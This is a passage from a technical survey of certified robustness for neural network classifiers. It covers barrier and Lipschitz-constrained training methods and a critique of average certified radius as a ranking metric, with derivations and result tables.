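- the cross-entropy of the classifier on noisy images
- |min(σᵢ) − σ₀| / σ₀, which keeps the smallest standard deviation near a target σ₀
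- the l2 norm of the noise means, which keeps them from distorting the image.

None of these terms rewards volume. The method certifies only the l2 radius, using the formula with min(σᵢ) from the second section.

Hong and Hong reported certifying 45% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.5, compared with 14% for ordinary smoothing. But their theorem assumes that the noise stays the same when the input changes, while their generator computes new noise for every input.

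The means of the noise distributions make this problem worse. A generator could recognize the class of an image and shift the image towards a typical member of that class. The classifier would then be almost certain on every noisy copy, and the formula would give a large radius. But a tiny perturbation might still cause the generator to shift the image towards another class. The reported radii therefore do not show that the complete system is stable.

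### What training on log-volume would reward

The linear example shows what would happen if training maximized the volume of the best box. The following derivation does not come from any of the works above. Substituting ε_j = m/(n·|w_j|) into the log-volume gives

log-volume = n·log m − Σ log|w_j| − n·log n.

The last term is a constant, so training would raise the margin and lower the absolute values of the weights. Multiplying all the weights and the margin by ten doesn't change the objective, so it avoids the scaling problem of a loss that rewards only the margin. The same formula, with a different constant, describes the best ellipsoid for smoothing.

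Dividing by n gives a loss that can be compared with the negative logarithm of the uniform half-width. Up to a constant, the two losses are

−log m + log(geometric mean of |w_j|) for the best box, and

−log m + log(arithmetic mean of |w_j|) for the uniform box.

Changing from an arithmetic to a geometric mean greatly affects which weights training reduces. Halving a weight adds log 2 to the log-volume, whether the weight is large or small. The table compares four linear classifiers, each with a margin of 1.8. In the last column, each half-width is capped at 1.

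| Weights | Uniform half-width | Best box | Geometric mean | Geometric mean with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0.180 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| (0.5, 9) | 0.189 | (1.8, 0.1) | 0.424 | 0.380 |
| (1, 4.5) | 0.327 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| (0.1, 10) | 0.178 | (9, 0.09) | 0.900 | 0.412 |

Without a limit, halving the small weight is worth as much as halving the large one, although only halving the large weight makes the classifier much more robust to uniform perturbations. The classifier in the last row has by far the largest box but is the least robust of the four in the l-infinity norm. Training could also lower the loss indefinitely by pushing a single weight towards zero.

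Limiting the half-widths removes the infinite reward and makes halving the large weight the best of the three changes. It doesn't completely remove the conflict, because moving from the first row to the last still raises the limited geometric mean from 0.300 to 0.412 while the uniform half-width falls. To prevent this, a training method would need a separate constraint on the smallest half-width, such as the one in ANCER.

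For a neural network, the best box changes with the weights, but training would not have to differentiate through the whole search. By the envelope theorem, a standard result in optimization, the gradient of the best log-volume with respect to the network's weights θ is

−λ · ∂v/∂θ,

where λ is the final multiplier from the augmented Lagrangian and the box stays fixed. This holds if the search has converged and the bounds are differentiable at that point. In the linear example, λ approaches −2/1.8, or −1.11. An extra 0.01 of margin therefore adds about 0.011 to the log-volume.

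Each training step would first fit a box to the input, then raise the certified margin over that box. ACERT does something similar but finds only one number per input. Fitting a non-uniform box takes several rounds of gradient descent for every training image, with new bounds computed at every step. Reusing the box from the previous pass through the data might reduce this computation, since the shapes vary so little between images.

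Liu and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues, and Hong and Hong do not train a network's weights on log-volume, so their experiments do not test whether this objective works in practice. Other researchers may have trained networks this way.

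## Can a logarithmic barrier hold a certificate in place while a network trains?

The previous section described how to search for the best region around an input while the network's weights stay fixed. During training, the weights change at every step, and a certificate that was valid before a step may fail after it. A log barrier is a standard tool for keeping a constraint satisfied throughout an optimization. It works well for a single certificate that covers the whole network, such as a bound on the Lipschitz constant, but maintaining separate certificates around thousands of training images this way is much harder.

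### How a log barrier works

The slack of a constraint is the amount by which it is satisfied. In the linear example, the largest uniform half-width is the largest ε with 10ε ≤ 1.8, so the slack is 1.8 − 10ε. The log barrier method drops the constraint and minimizes

−ε − (1/t)·log(1.8 − 10ε),

where t is a positive constant. The second term goes to infinity as the slack approaches zero, so the minimizer always lies strictly inside the feasible set, the set of values that satisfy the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives a slack of 10/t, and therefore

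ε = 0.18 − 1/t.

The half-width is 0.08 at t = 10, 0.17 at t = 100 and 0.179 at t = 1,000. As t grows, the barrier fades everywhere except close to the edge, and the minimizer approaches the true optimum of 0.18.

Starting with a very large t would make the problem hard to solve, because the barrier's slope changes abruptly near the edge. In this example, the curvature at the minimizer equals t, so gradient descent is stable there only if the step size is below 2/t. The usual method therefore solves the problem for a moderate t, raises t, and solves it again starting from the previous minimizer.

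### How close the result is to the optimum

In the example, the barrier's half-width is exactly 1/t short of the best one. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) restate the general result in *Constrained Deep Networks*. With P constraints on each of N data points, the barrier's solution is within PN/t of the best possible objective value.

The result follows from the barrier's slope. At the minimizer, the barrier pushes against each constraint with a force of

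λ = 1/(t · slack),

which serves as that constraint's Lagrange multiplier. These multipliers give a lower bound on the best achievable objective. The bound lies below the barrier's own result by the sum of λ · slack over all the constraints, and each of these products is 1/t. This difference is called the duality gap. In the example, λ is 0.1 for every t, which is also the rate at which the best half-width grows with the available margin.

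The argument holds only when the objective and constraints are convex, so that any point where the forces balance is a global minimum. The training loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so the forces can balance at a poor solution. The barrier can still keep the constraint satisfied, but PN/t no longer measures how much better the network could be.

Even for a convex problem, the t required for a given gap grows with the number of constraints. With one constraint for each of 50,000 training images, a gap of 0.01 requires t = 5 million.

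### Three uses of a negative logarithm

A search for the largest box could combine the previous section's volume objective with a barrier. In the linear example, it would minimize

−log ε₁ − log ε₂ − (1/t)·log(1.8 − ε₁ − 9ε₂).

At t = 100, the solution is (0.896, 0.0995), close to the best box of (0.9, 0.1). The logarithms of the half-widths are the objective, so they keep full weight as t grows and determine which box is best. If the search maximized the sum of the half-widths instead, the best box would be (1.8, 0), which has no area. The loss −log r on a certified radius is also an objective in this sense.

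The logarithm of the slack serves only to enforce the constraint. Its weight shrinks to zero, and another barrier function would lead to the same box in the limit.

Cross-entropy is infinite only when the true class's probability is zero. At the boundary between two classes it is 0.693, so it does not prevent a training step from pushing a correctly classified input across that boundary. A barrier on the logit margin would be infinite at the boundary.

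### Why the plain barrier is awkward for deep networks

The plain barrier needs a feasible starting point, because the logarithm of a negative slack is undefined. The textbook way to find one is to first solve a problem that minimizes the largest violation. Kervadec and colleagues point out that this problem is as difficult as the original one for a deep network. They suggest that this is why deep learning researchers have mostly ignored barrier methods.

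Suppose we require a positive certified margin on every training image. An untrained network with ten classes misclassifies about nine in ten images, so nearly every constraint fails at the start. There may also be no choice of weights that satisfies all of them.

A gradient step can also leave the feasible set. In the linear example, suppose the search has reached ε = 0.17 at t = 100 and then raises t to 1,000. The slope of the new objective is −0.9, so a step size of 0.02 moves ε to 0.188, where the slack is −0.08. The optimizer can check the slack and shorten the step. For a network trained on small batches, however, this check would require certifying every training image after every step.

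### Extending the barrier beyond the edge

Kervadec and colleagues replace the logarithm near the edge with a straight line. For a slack of s, their penalty is

−(1/t)·log s if s ≥ 1/t², and

−t·s + (2/t)·log t + 1/t if s < 1/t².

The two pieces have the same value and slope where they meet, and the line extends over all negative slack values. Training can therefore start from weights that violate the constraints. In the linear example with t = 10, suppose the search starts at ε = 0.3, well outside the feasible set, where the slope is 99. With a step size of 0.001, ε moves to 0.201 and then to 0.102, which is feasible. The minimizer is still 0.08, as with the plain barrier.

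Kervadec and colleagues describe the extended function as twice differentiable, but its second derivative drops from t³ to zero where the pieces meet. This doesn't affect methods that use only the gradient.

For a convex problem, the PN/t bound on the duality gap still holds if the solution is feasible. But the solution may now be infeasible, because the penalty for violating a constraint is finite. The slope of that penalty never exceeds t, so a constraint that needs a larger multiplier will be violated. In the linear example, the necessary multiplier is 0.1. At t = 0.05, the gain from widening the box exceeds the added penalty, so ε grows without limit.

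Raising t fixes this but makes the penalty steep. At t = 1,000, the slope outside the feasible set is 9,999, so one update with a step size of 0.02 would move ε from 0.188 to about −200. A large t also gives the most weight to images that may be impossible to certify. At t = 100, an image that violates its constraint has 10,000 times the weight of an image with a slack of 1.

Ordinary penalties have a different weakness. They are zero whenever a constraint is satisfied, so they don't discourage a step that fixes one constraint from violating another. The extended barrier discourages violations before they happen, and Kervadec and colleagues expected this to help most when constraints compete.

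The extended barrier was tested on image segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an object. The networks had little or no pixel-level labelling and learned mainly from constraints, such as limits on the object's size and position. Results were scored with the Dice index, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the true object. On prostate scans with many competing constraints derived from bounding boxes, the extended barrier scored 0.813, while an ordinary penalty and two methods with explicit multipliers all scored zero. With only a size constraint and a few labelled points, the extended barrier scored 0.823 and the best alternative with explicit multipliers scored 0.790. The barrier slowed training by at most 5%.

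Kervadec and colleagues mention adversarial robustness only as a possible application. Their experiments support using the extended barrier to balance many constraints, but a network trained with it would still need separate certification afterwards.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, cite work on such relaxed barriers going back to 1992 and use the same function to fine-tune language models whose responses must meet minimum scores for properties such as harmlessness. They take one gradient step for each value of the barrier parameter and acknowledge that this is not guaranteed to converge. Their constraints apply to average scores, so individual responses can still fall short, whereas a certificate must hold for every input in its region.

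### A barrier on the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz bound avoids most of these difficulties. It is one constraint on the weights, so checking it does not involve the training images. It also certifies every correctly classified input within the l2 radius margin/(√2·L) from the first section.

Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, enforce such a bound with a barrier. Their constraint is tighter than the product of layer constants because it takes account of how the activation functions behave. A network with one hidden neuron shows how it works. Let the output be w₁·φ(w₀x), where φ is an activation function with a slope between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. If two inputs differ by Δx, the neuron's outputs differ by some Δh between 0 and w₀Δx, so

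Δh·(w₀Δx − Δh) ≥ 0.

Now suppose that some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

L²Δx² − (w₁Δh)² ≥ 2λ·Δh·(w₀Δx − Δh)

for all Δx and Δh. The right side cannot be negative for differences that the network can produce, so the output changes by at most L·|Δx|. This condition is equivalent to requiring that the symmetric matrix M with rows

(L², −λw₀, 0), (−λw₀, 2λ, −w₁) and (0, −w₁, 1)

has no negative eigenvalues. In a larger network, the weights become weight matrices, and every hidden neuron has its own λ.

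The slack is now a matrix, so the barrier uses its determinant, which is the product of its eigenvalues:

training loss − ρ·log det M.

As the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, so does the determinant, and the loss goes to infinity. The constant ρ corresponds to 1/t and can shrink during training.

With L = 2, w₁ = 1 and λ = 1, the determinant is 4 − w₀². The barrier therefore keeps w₀ below 2, the value above which the network's Lipschitz constant, |w₀w₁|, exceeds the limit. If the training loss falls by 1 for each unit increase in w₀, training stops at w₀ = 1.90 with ρ = 0.1 and at w₀ = 1.99 with ρ = 0.01.

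The choice of the multiplier λ affects how tight the bound is. If w₁ is 0.5, the true limit on w₀ is 4, but λ = 1 allows only 2.65, while λ = 0.25 allows the full 4. Pauli and colleagues can fix the multipliers in advance or train them along with the weights. Training them makes the constraint nonlinear, because it multiplies weights and multipliers together, but a barrier can still handle the constraint because it needs only gradients.

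A barrier enforces whatever inequality the designer chooses, so the inequality must be valid. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a version of this constraint with extra multipliers that couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found a counterexample with two hidden neurons. The network approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but the coupled constraint can be satisfied with any positive bound, however small. The later methods use one multiplier per neuron, for which the proof is sound.

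### Keeping every step feasible

Any network with small enough weights satisfies this constraint, so a feasible starting point is easy to find. After each step, the method attempts a Cholesky factorization, which writes M as a lower triangular matrix times its transpose. The factorization succeeds exactly when all the eigenvalues of M are positive. The sign of the determinant would be a weaker test, since two negative eigenvalues also give a positive determinant. Each successful factorization proves the Lipschitz bound for the current weights, apart from the rounding errors discussed in the first section.

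The check adds no computation, because the method already factorizes M to compute its inverse, which is the gradient of log det M. To keep the iterates feasible, Pauli and colleagues use small step sizes and reduce them as training proceeds. They note that searching for the largest feasible step would also work but take more computation.

The matrix has one row for every input feature, hidden neuron and output, so it grows with the network. But each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so all the blocks outside the diagonal band are zero. The method can therefore factorize one block per layer instead of the whole matrix. Computing the gradient also requires only the entries of the inverse in this band.

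For a digit classifier with 196 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons, and ten outputs, M has 336 rows. The work needed to factorize a matrix grows with the cube of its size. Factorizing the three blocks after the input block therefore takes about 1/37 of the work of factorizing the whole matrix, not counting the products that link the blocks.

### The barrier against ADMM

The 2020 method enforces the same kind of bound with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. It keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

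1. Train the first copy on the data, with a penalty for differing from the second.
2. Find the second copy that satisfies the matrix constraint and stays close to the first.
3. Update the multipliers that pull the two copies together, as in the augmented Lagrangian method of the previous section.

The Lipschitz bound holds for the second copy at every iteration, but not necessarily for the first. Step 2 is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem with a matrix constraint. The time needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, which here are the network's weights. The method also has to fix the λ values in advance to keep the constraint linear.

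The 2022 paper compares the methods on a toy problem with two input features and three classes. The networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons, and the Lipschitz limit was 50. Projection solves a semidefinite program after every step to move the weights back into the feasible set. Times are relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Mean Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
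| Ordinary training | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Projection | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.4 |
| ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Barrier, fixed λ | 48.0 | 90.4% | 1.3 |
| Barrier, trained λ | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.2 |

Every constrained network stayed below the limit in all 20 runs. The barrier method was about as accurate as projection and much faster than either alternative.

The barrier's advantage over ADMM is much clearer in speed than in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the barrier took 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, and ADMM took 104 times as long as ordinary training. The barrier network had 98.2% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 16.7, and the ADMM network had 88.3% with a bound of 7.8. These accuracies are not directly comparable because the bounds differ by a factor of about two. The 2020 paper on a version of ADMM that minimizes the Lipschitz bound reported 96.5% accuracy with a bound of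 8.7, on a network with one hidden layer.

Neither paper reports certified radii or certified accuracy. Lowering the Lipschitz constant enlarges the certified regions only if the margins shrink proportionally less, so these results don't show how much the regions grew.

Pauli and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, scores them. The discriminator must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The discriminator was too large for the best estimate of this constant, so they used a cruder calculation that overstates it. The calculated constant was about 0.005 with weight clipping, a common method that restricted the discriminator far more than necessary. It was above 1,000 with the gradient penalty and about 1.4 with the barrier, although training with the barrier had enforced a limit of 1. The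 barrier took 2.4 times as long per run as weight clipping.

### Satisfying the constraint by construction

A direct parameterization removes the constraint by writing the weights as a function of free variables, chosen so that every value of those variables gives a feasible network. In the linear example, one can set the slack equal to v², so that

ε = (1.8 − v²)/10.

Any v gives a valid half-width ε, and gradient descent on −ε leads to v = 0 and ε = 0.18. This reaches the optimum without a barrier or a feasibility check.

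Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, do this for networks whose hidden values z solve an equation, z = φ(Wz + Ux + b). Ordinary layered networks are a special case. With one hidden neuron and an output of w_o·z, their formula for the hidden weight is

w = 1 − ψ·(w_o²/(2γ) + u²/(2γψ²) + v² + c),

where γ is the required Lipschitz bound, ψ is a positive number that training can change, v is free and c is a small positive constant. Substituting this into the matrix constraint leaves a slack of 2(v² + c), which is positive for every v. The full formula replaces these numbers with matrices and covers every network that satisfies the constraint.

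On handwritten digits, training took 14.8 seconds per pass through the data with a limit of γ = 5, compared with 16.1 for the unconstrained network. With γ = 1, the test error was 2.4%, compared with 2.1% without a constraint. An attack showed that the true Lipschitz constant was at least 0.865, so the bound of 1 was close to exact. Under attacks of l2 size up to 5, the error was 19% for the γ = 1 network and 49% for the unconstrained one. These attacks used a simple gradient method, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

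Revay and colleagues argued that barriers become a major bottleneck even for networks with about 100 neurons. Two years later, Pauli and colleagues trained a digit network of 130 hidden neurons with a barrier, and it took only 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The banded structure of their matrix probably explains much of the difference. An equilibrium network can connect every hidden neuron to every other, so its matrix need not be banded.

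The main drawback of direct parameterization is that each type of network needs its own formula. In *LipKernel*, Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive one for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. Each layer satisfies a smaller matrix inequality by construction, and together these inequalities bound the whole network. LipKernel constructs the filters directly, so the finished network runs like any other convolutional network. This is orders of magnitude faster than with earlier formulas, which used the Fourier transform of the image and so added computation every time the network ran. A barrier needs no such derivation and works with any differentiable matrix constraint, including constraints on the stability of a control system.

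### Convex and sketched methods of 2025 and 2026

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, propose two methods. Lip-Loop rewrites the network so that the matrix constraint is linear in the transformed weights and the multipliers together, which means that neither has to stay fixed. The training loss remains non-convex, so Lip-Loop still uses ADMM and solves a semidefinite program at every iteration.

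On handwritten digits, Lip-Loop had 97.1% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 9.8. The log-det barrier had 97.2% with a bound of 16.9, and the 2020 ADMM method had 96.3% with a bound of 13.2. Lip-Loop's loss penalizes larger bounds, while the barrier only keeps the bound below a chosen limit, so the gap between their bounds may partly reflect these different objectives.

The other method, RS-LMI, is meant for larger networks. It limits the stretch of each layer separately and multiplies the limits, which brings back the loose product bound of the first section. To save computation, it tests each layer only on a random subspace, using the condition

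Gᵀ(τI − WᵀW)G has no negative eigenvalues,

where W is the layer's weight matrix, √τ is the claimed limit on its stretch and G is a random matrix with few columns. A penalty in the loss discourages violations.

ul Abdeen and colleagues claim that the resulting bound holds with high probability, but the condition can miss a single direction of large stretch. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves all other lengths unchanged. A random subspace of 10 dimensions contains, on average, 1% of the squared length of that direction. The largest stretch within the subspace is then about √(1 + 99 × 0.01), or 1.41, so the test would accept a limit seven times too small. A valid certificate requires computing each layer's true largest singular value after training.

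ul Abdeen and colleagues used RS-LMI to train an 18-layer network on ImageNet to 63% accuracy in about 26 minutes, and reported a Lipschitz bound of 65,464. Even if this bound is valid, certifying a change of one brightness level in one colour value would require a logit margin of about 363, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they reported a bound of 13.6 and 83% accuracy. If that bound is valid, a margin of 2.7 would be enough to certify a radius of 36/255, but they do not report how many images have such a margin.

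Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, restore the convexity that the duality-gap result needs. They start from a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer and fix both its output weights and the set of hidden neurons active for each training input. The prediction on the training data is then a linear function of the remaining weights. If the multipliers are also fixed, minimizing the squared error plus a penalty on the Lipschitz bound is a convex problem. An interior-point solver, from the same family as the log barrier method, can find its global optimum.

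The starting network is one of the allowed solutions, so the result is never worse than the start. The method alternates between solving this problem and updating the multipliers, and the objective never rises. But the optimum is global only among networks with the same on/off pattern. Keeping that pattern requires one inequality for each pair of neuron and training input, or 100,000 for 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs. The experiments covered regression, where the network predicts a number. On some datasets, the refined networks had the lowest median error across clean and attacked inputs.

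The table gives the largest networks in the experiments described above.

| Method | How it treats the constraint | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM, 2020 | Semidefinite program at every iteration | One hidden layer of 50 neurons, handwritten digits |
| Log-det barrier, 2022 | Barrier and a check after each step | Classifier with hidden layers of 100 and 30 neurons; discriminator with three hidden layers, 18 × 18 images |
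| Equilibrium networks, 2020 | Satisfied by construction | Convolutional network, SVHN |
| RS-LMI, 2025 | Penalty on a random subspace | 18-layer network, ImageNet |
| Convex restriction, 2026 | Convex program with a Lipschitz penalty | One hidden layer of 100 neurons, regression |

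## Does a larger average radius mean a more robust classifier?

Most papers on training for randomized smoothing rank methods by average certified radius (ACR) because it summarizes the whole certified accuracy curve in one number. Misclassified inputs count as having a radius of zero. Sun and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should stop ranking methods this way, because a classifier's ACR can rise while the classifier gets worse on many inputs.

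### The area under the certified-accuracy curve

Zhai and colleagues note that ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. An input with certified radius rᵢ counts as certified at every radius up to rᵢ and at none beyond it. In a test set of m inputs, it therefore adds a strip of length rᵢ and height 1/m to the area. The strips add up to

(r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + rₘ) / m,

which is the ACR. For example, suppose three inputs have radii of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Certified accuracy is 2/3 up to a radius of 0.2 and 1/3 from there to 0.7, so the area is 0.133 + 0.167 = 0.3, the mean of the three radii.

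The argument for ACR is that it can rank two methods even when their certified accuracy curves cross, as they often do. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 0.25, for example, MACER certified more images at radius 0.5 and SmoothAdv certified more at 0.75. MACER had the higher ACR, which is the area under the curve (0.556 versus 0.538).

Ranking classifiers by ACR gives every radius equal weight. If an attacker's budget is equally likely to be any value from zero to the largest certifiable radius, then ACR divided by that radius is the probability that a random test input has a certificate covering the budget. An engineer who expects mostly small perturbations would give more weight to small radii.

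Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customized the base model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported average certified radius (ACR), and seven based their claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### A constant classifier with an unlimited average radius

Consider a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the most common class. With K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the test inputs. All N noisy copies of an input receive the same label, so the lower confidence bound on p_A is α^(1/N), and

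ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right side grows without limit. Sun and colleagues conclude that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, given enough samples. To exceed a target M, N must be larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.)

The certificates are correct, since no perturbation can change the prediction of a constant classifier. But under ACR, unlimited robustness on one class can make up for errors on all the others.

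The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of noisy samples per image. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, its ACR is only 0.38, while ordinary Gaussian training scores 0.534 on CIFAR-10 at that noise level. The constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per image to reach 0.844, the highest score in the experiments below. With two classes, however, it scores 1.91 at 100,000 samples.

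The number of samples can change how two classifiers rank, as in an example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier is constant, and the other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every input.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 copies, the lower at 100, and the higher again from 200 onward. At 100,000 copies, it certifies half the inputs up to a radius of 3.81, while the other classifier certifies every input up to about 1.27 and none beyond. The constant classifier's ACR is therefore 1.91 against 1.27, although the other classifier is better against every attacker with a budget below 1.27.

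Capping each radius at the largest budget of interest would fix the problem in this example. With a cap of 1, the scores are 0.5 and 1. ACERT's trade-off score, described in an earlier section, includes such a cap.

Smoothing an ordinary network can also produce a nearly constant classifier. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Before smoothing, its accuracy on the ten classes ranged from 78% to 96%. After smoothing with σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on at least eight others.

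This happens because smoothing shrinks regions surrounded by other classes. Suppose one of two classes occupies an interval of half-width 1 on a line, and the other class occupies the rest. A noisy copy of the interval's centre point stays inside the interval with probability 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. Once σ exceeds about 1.48, this probability is less than one half, and the smoothed classifier predicts the other class everywhere.

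Training with noise reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues raised σ from 0.12 to 0.50 in both training and smoothing, ACR rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but accuracy on the worst class fell from 67.8% to 42.4%. At σ = 1.00, ACR was almost unchanged at 0.50, while worst-class accuracy fell further, to 20.8%.

### Why confident inputs dominate the average

The steep slope of Φ⁻¹ near 1, which MACER limits with a hinge during training, also affects ACR. The slope of the radius in p_A is

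σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues calculate that this adds as much to ACR as raising another input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. Their figure allows for sampling error at N = 100,000. With exact probabilities, it would be 0.78.

In gradient descent on ACR, an input whose p_A is below one half would have no effect, because a small increase in p_A leaves its radius at zero. Above one half, the slope of the radius with respect to p_A is at least 2.5σ, although Sun and colleagues describe it as close to zero near one half.

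The slope alone does not prove that ACR is biased. ACR weights every unit of radius equally, and its slope is steep only when measured against p_A. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 also means removing 90% of the base classifier's remaining errors, which may be difficult. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that raising p_A on confident inputs is not necessarily easier, so their case for a harmful effect on training depends on their experiments.

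### What established methods do to hard inputs

For these experiments, p_A is best read as the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. An input is hard if this share is below one half and easy if it is above.

Sun and colleagues compared the distribution of p_A after Gaussian training with that after later methods, including SmoothAdv, consistency regularization and CAT-RS. On CIFAR-10, the later methods left more images with p_A near 0 and more with p_A near 1. Gaussian training had the highest accuracy at all three noise levels. At σ = 1.0, it classified 51.5% of test images correctly, compared with 39.5% to 45.7% for the later methods. On ImageNet, the later methods also left more images with p_A below one half.

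The comparison depends partly on how Gaussian training is run. In the original MACER experiments at σ = 0.25, Gaussian training reached 75% accuracy, six percentage points below MACER. Sun and colleagues ran it with four noisy copies of each image and obtained 81.3%, higher than any of the later methods.

They also measured how strongly each image influences the network's weight updates, using the norm of its loss gradient. After Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the average norm for easy images was 0.45 times the average for hard ones. The ratio was 0.78 for consistency regularization, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which also had the highest ACR of the five. The ratio does not rank the methods exactly by ACR, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularization but a lower ACR.

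### A record average radius without the hard inputs

If ACR mainly rewards easy inputs, then training that ignores hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding three steps to Gaussian training:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, discard every training image whose estimated p_A is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ.
2. Sample the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius is large. The estimate uses only 16 noisy copies, so no image receives more than about 1.64 times the basic weight.
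3. For each noise vector, search for a nearby one of the same length that makes the network misclassify the image, and train on that instead.

The third step replaces a noise vector only if the network classifies the noisy copy correctly. It therefore produces useful training examples from images that the network almost never misclassifies under random noise, without adding emphasis to hard images. The replacement has the same length as the original vector, so it has the same probability density under the Gaussian distribution.

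On CIFAR-10, the first step kept 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. The table gives test results at σ = 1.0. The last column, which is not in the paper, approximates the area under each curve up to a radius of 1.0, using the published certified accuracies at intervals of 0.25.

| Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | ACR | Area up to 1.0 |
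|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% | 0.534 | 0.369 |
| MACER | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% | 0.760 | 0.344 |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% | 0.790 | 0.370 |
| Consistency | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 0.757 | 0.378 |
| SmoothMix | 42.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% | 0.788 | 0.364 |
| CAT-RS | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% | 0.815 | 0.372 |
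| Easy-input training | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% | 0.844 | 0.366 |

Easy-input training has the highest ACR, at 0.844 compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. However, radii up to 1.0 contribute slightly less to its ACR than to that of Gaussian training. Its entire advantage over Gaussian training comes from radii above 1.0, which contribute more than half of its ACR.

At the lower noise levels, easy-input training and CAT-RS are effectively tied. Easy-input training scored 0.564 at σ = 0.25 and 0.760 at σ = 0.5, compared with 0.562 and 0.757 for CAT-RS, but its averages over three runs were 0.561 and 0.759. On ImageNet, without the second step, easy-input training came close to the best earlier method at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 but was further behind at σ = 1.0, where it scored 1.042 compared with 1.071.

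Sun and colleagues also tested each combination of the three steps. These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1.0:

| Steps added to Gaussian training | Accuracy | Certified at 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 6.0% | 0.534 |
| Discard | 46.8% | 12.6% | 0.665 |
| Reweight | 49.9% | 13.6% | 0.695 |
| Noise search | 47.3% | 13.6% | 0.690 |
| Discard and reweight | 48.8% | 15.2% | 0.736 |
| Discard and noise search | 47.0% | 17.0% | 0.771 |
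| Reweight and noise search | 39.7% | 20.1% | 0.818 |
| All three | 42.0% | 20.6% | 0.844 |

Every step raises ACR, and reweighting with the noise search is enough to match CAT-RS. A higher ACR doesn't always come at the expense of hard inputs. Adding the discard step to reweighting and the noise search raised accuracy from 39.7% to 42.0%. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone barely changed accuracy (from 81.3% to 81.2%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. Some training images may be so hard to classify under noise that removing them helps the rest.

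The noise search has a clearer trade-off between ACR and accuracy. At σ = 0.5, increasing its maximum length from two steps to six raised ACR from 0.719 to 0.760 but lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 59.3%. With ten steps, certified accuracy at radius 1.75 was higher still, but ACR fell to 0.732. Tuning the search for ACR therefore means choosing six steps, with accuracy about seven points lower than with two.

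Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the methods developed since 2019, including their own, improved certified accuracy at large radii. At radius 2.0 in the first of these two tables, it rose from 6.0% with Gaussian training to between 16.6% and 20.6% with the later methods. These gains are useful to someone who needs large radii, but they raise ACR even when the user does not need them.

### Would the logarithm of the radius remove the bias?

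As shown earlier, using −log r as a loss gives more weight to inputs with small radii, so averaging log r over the test set might correct the bias towards easy inputs. The calculation below is original to this report and uses σ = 1 and exact probabilities.

| p_A | Radius | Slope of the radius | Slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| 0.84 | 0.99 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 37.5 | 16.1 |
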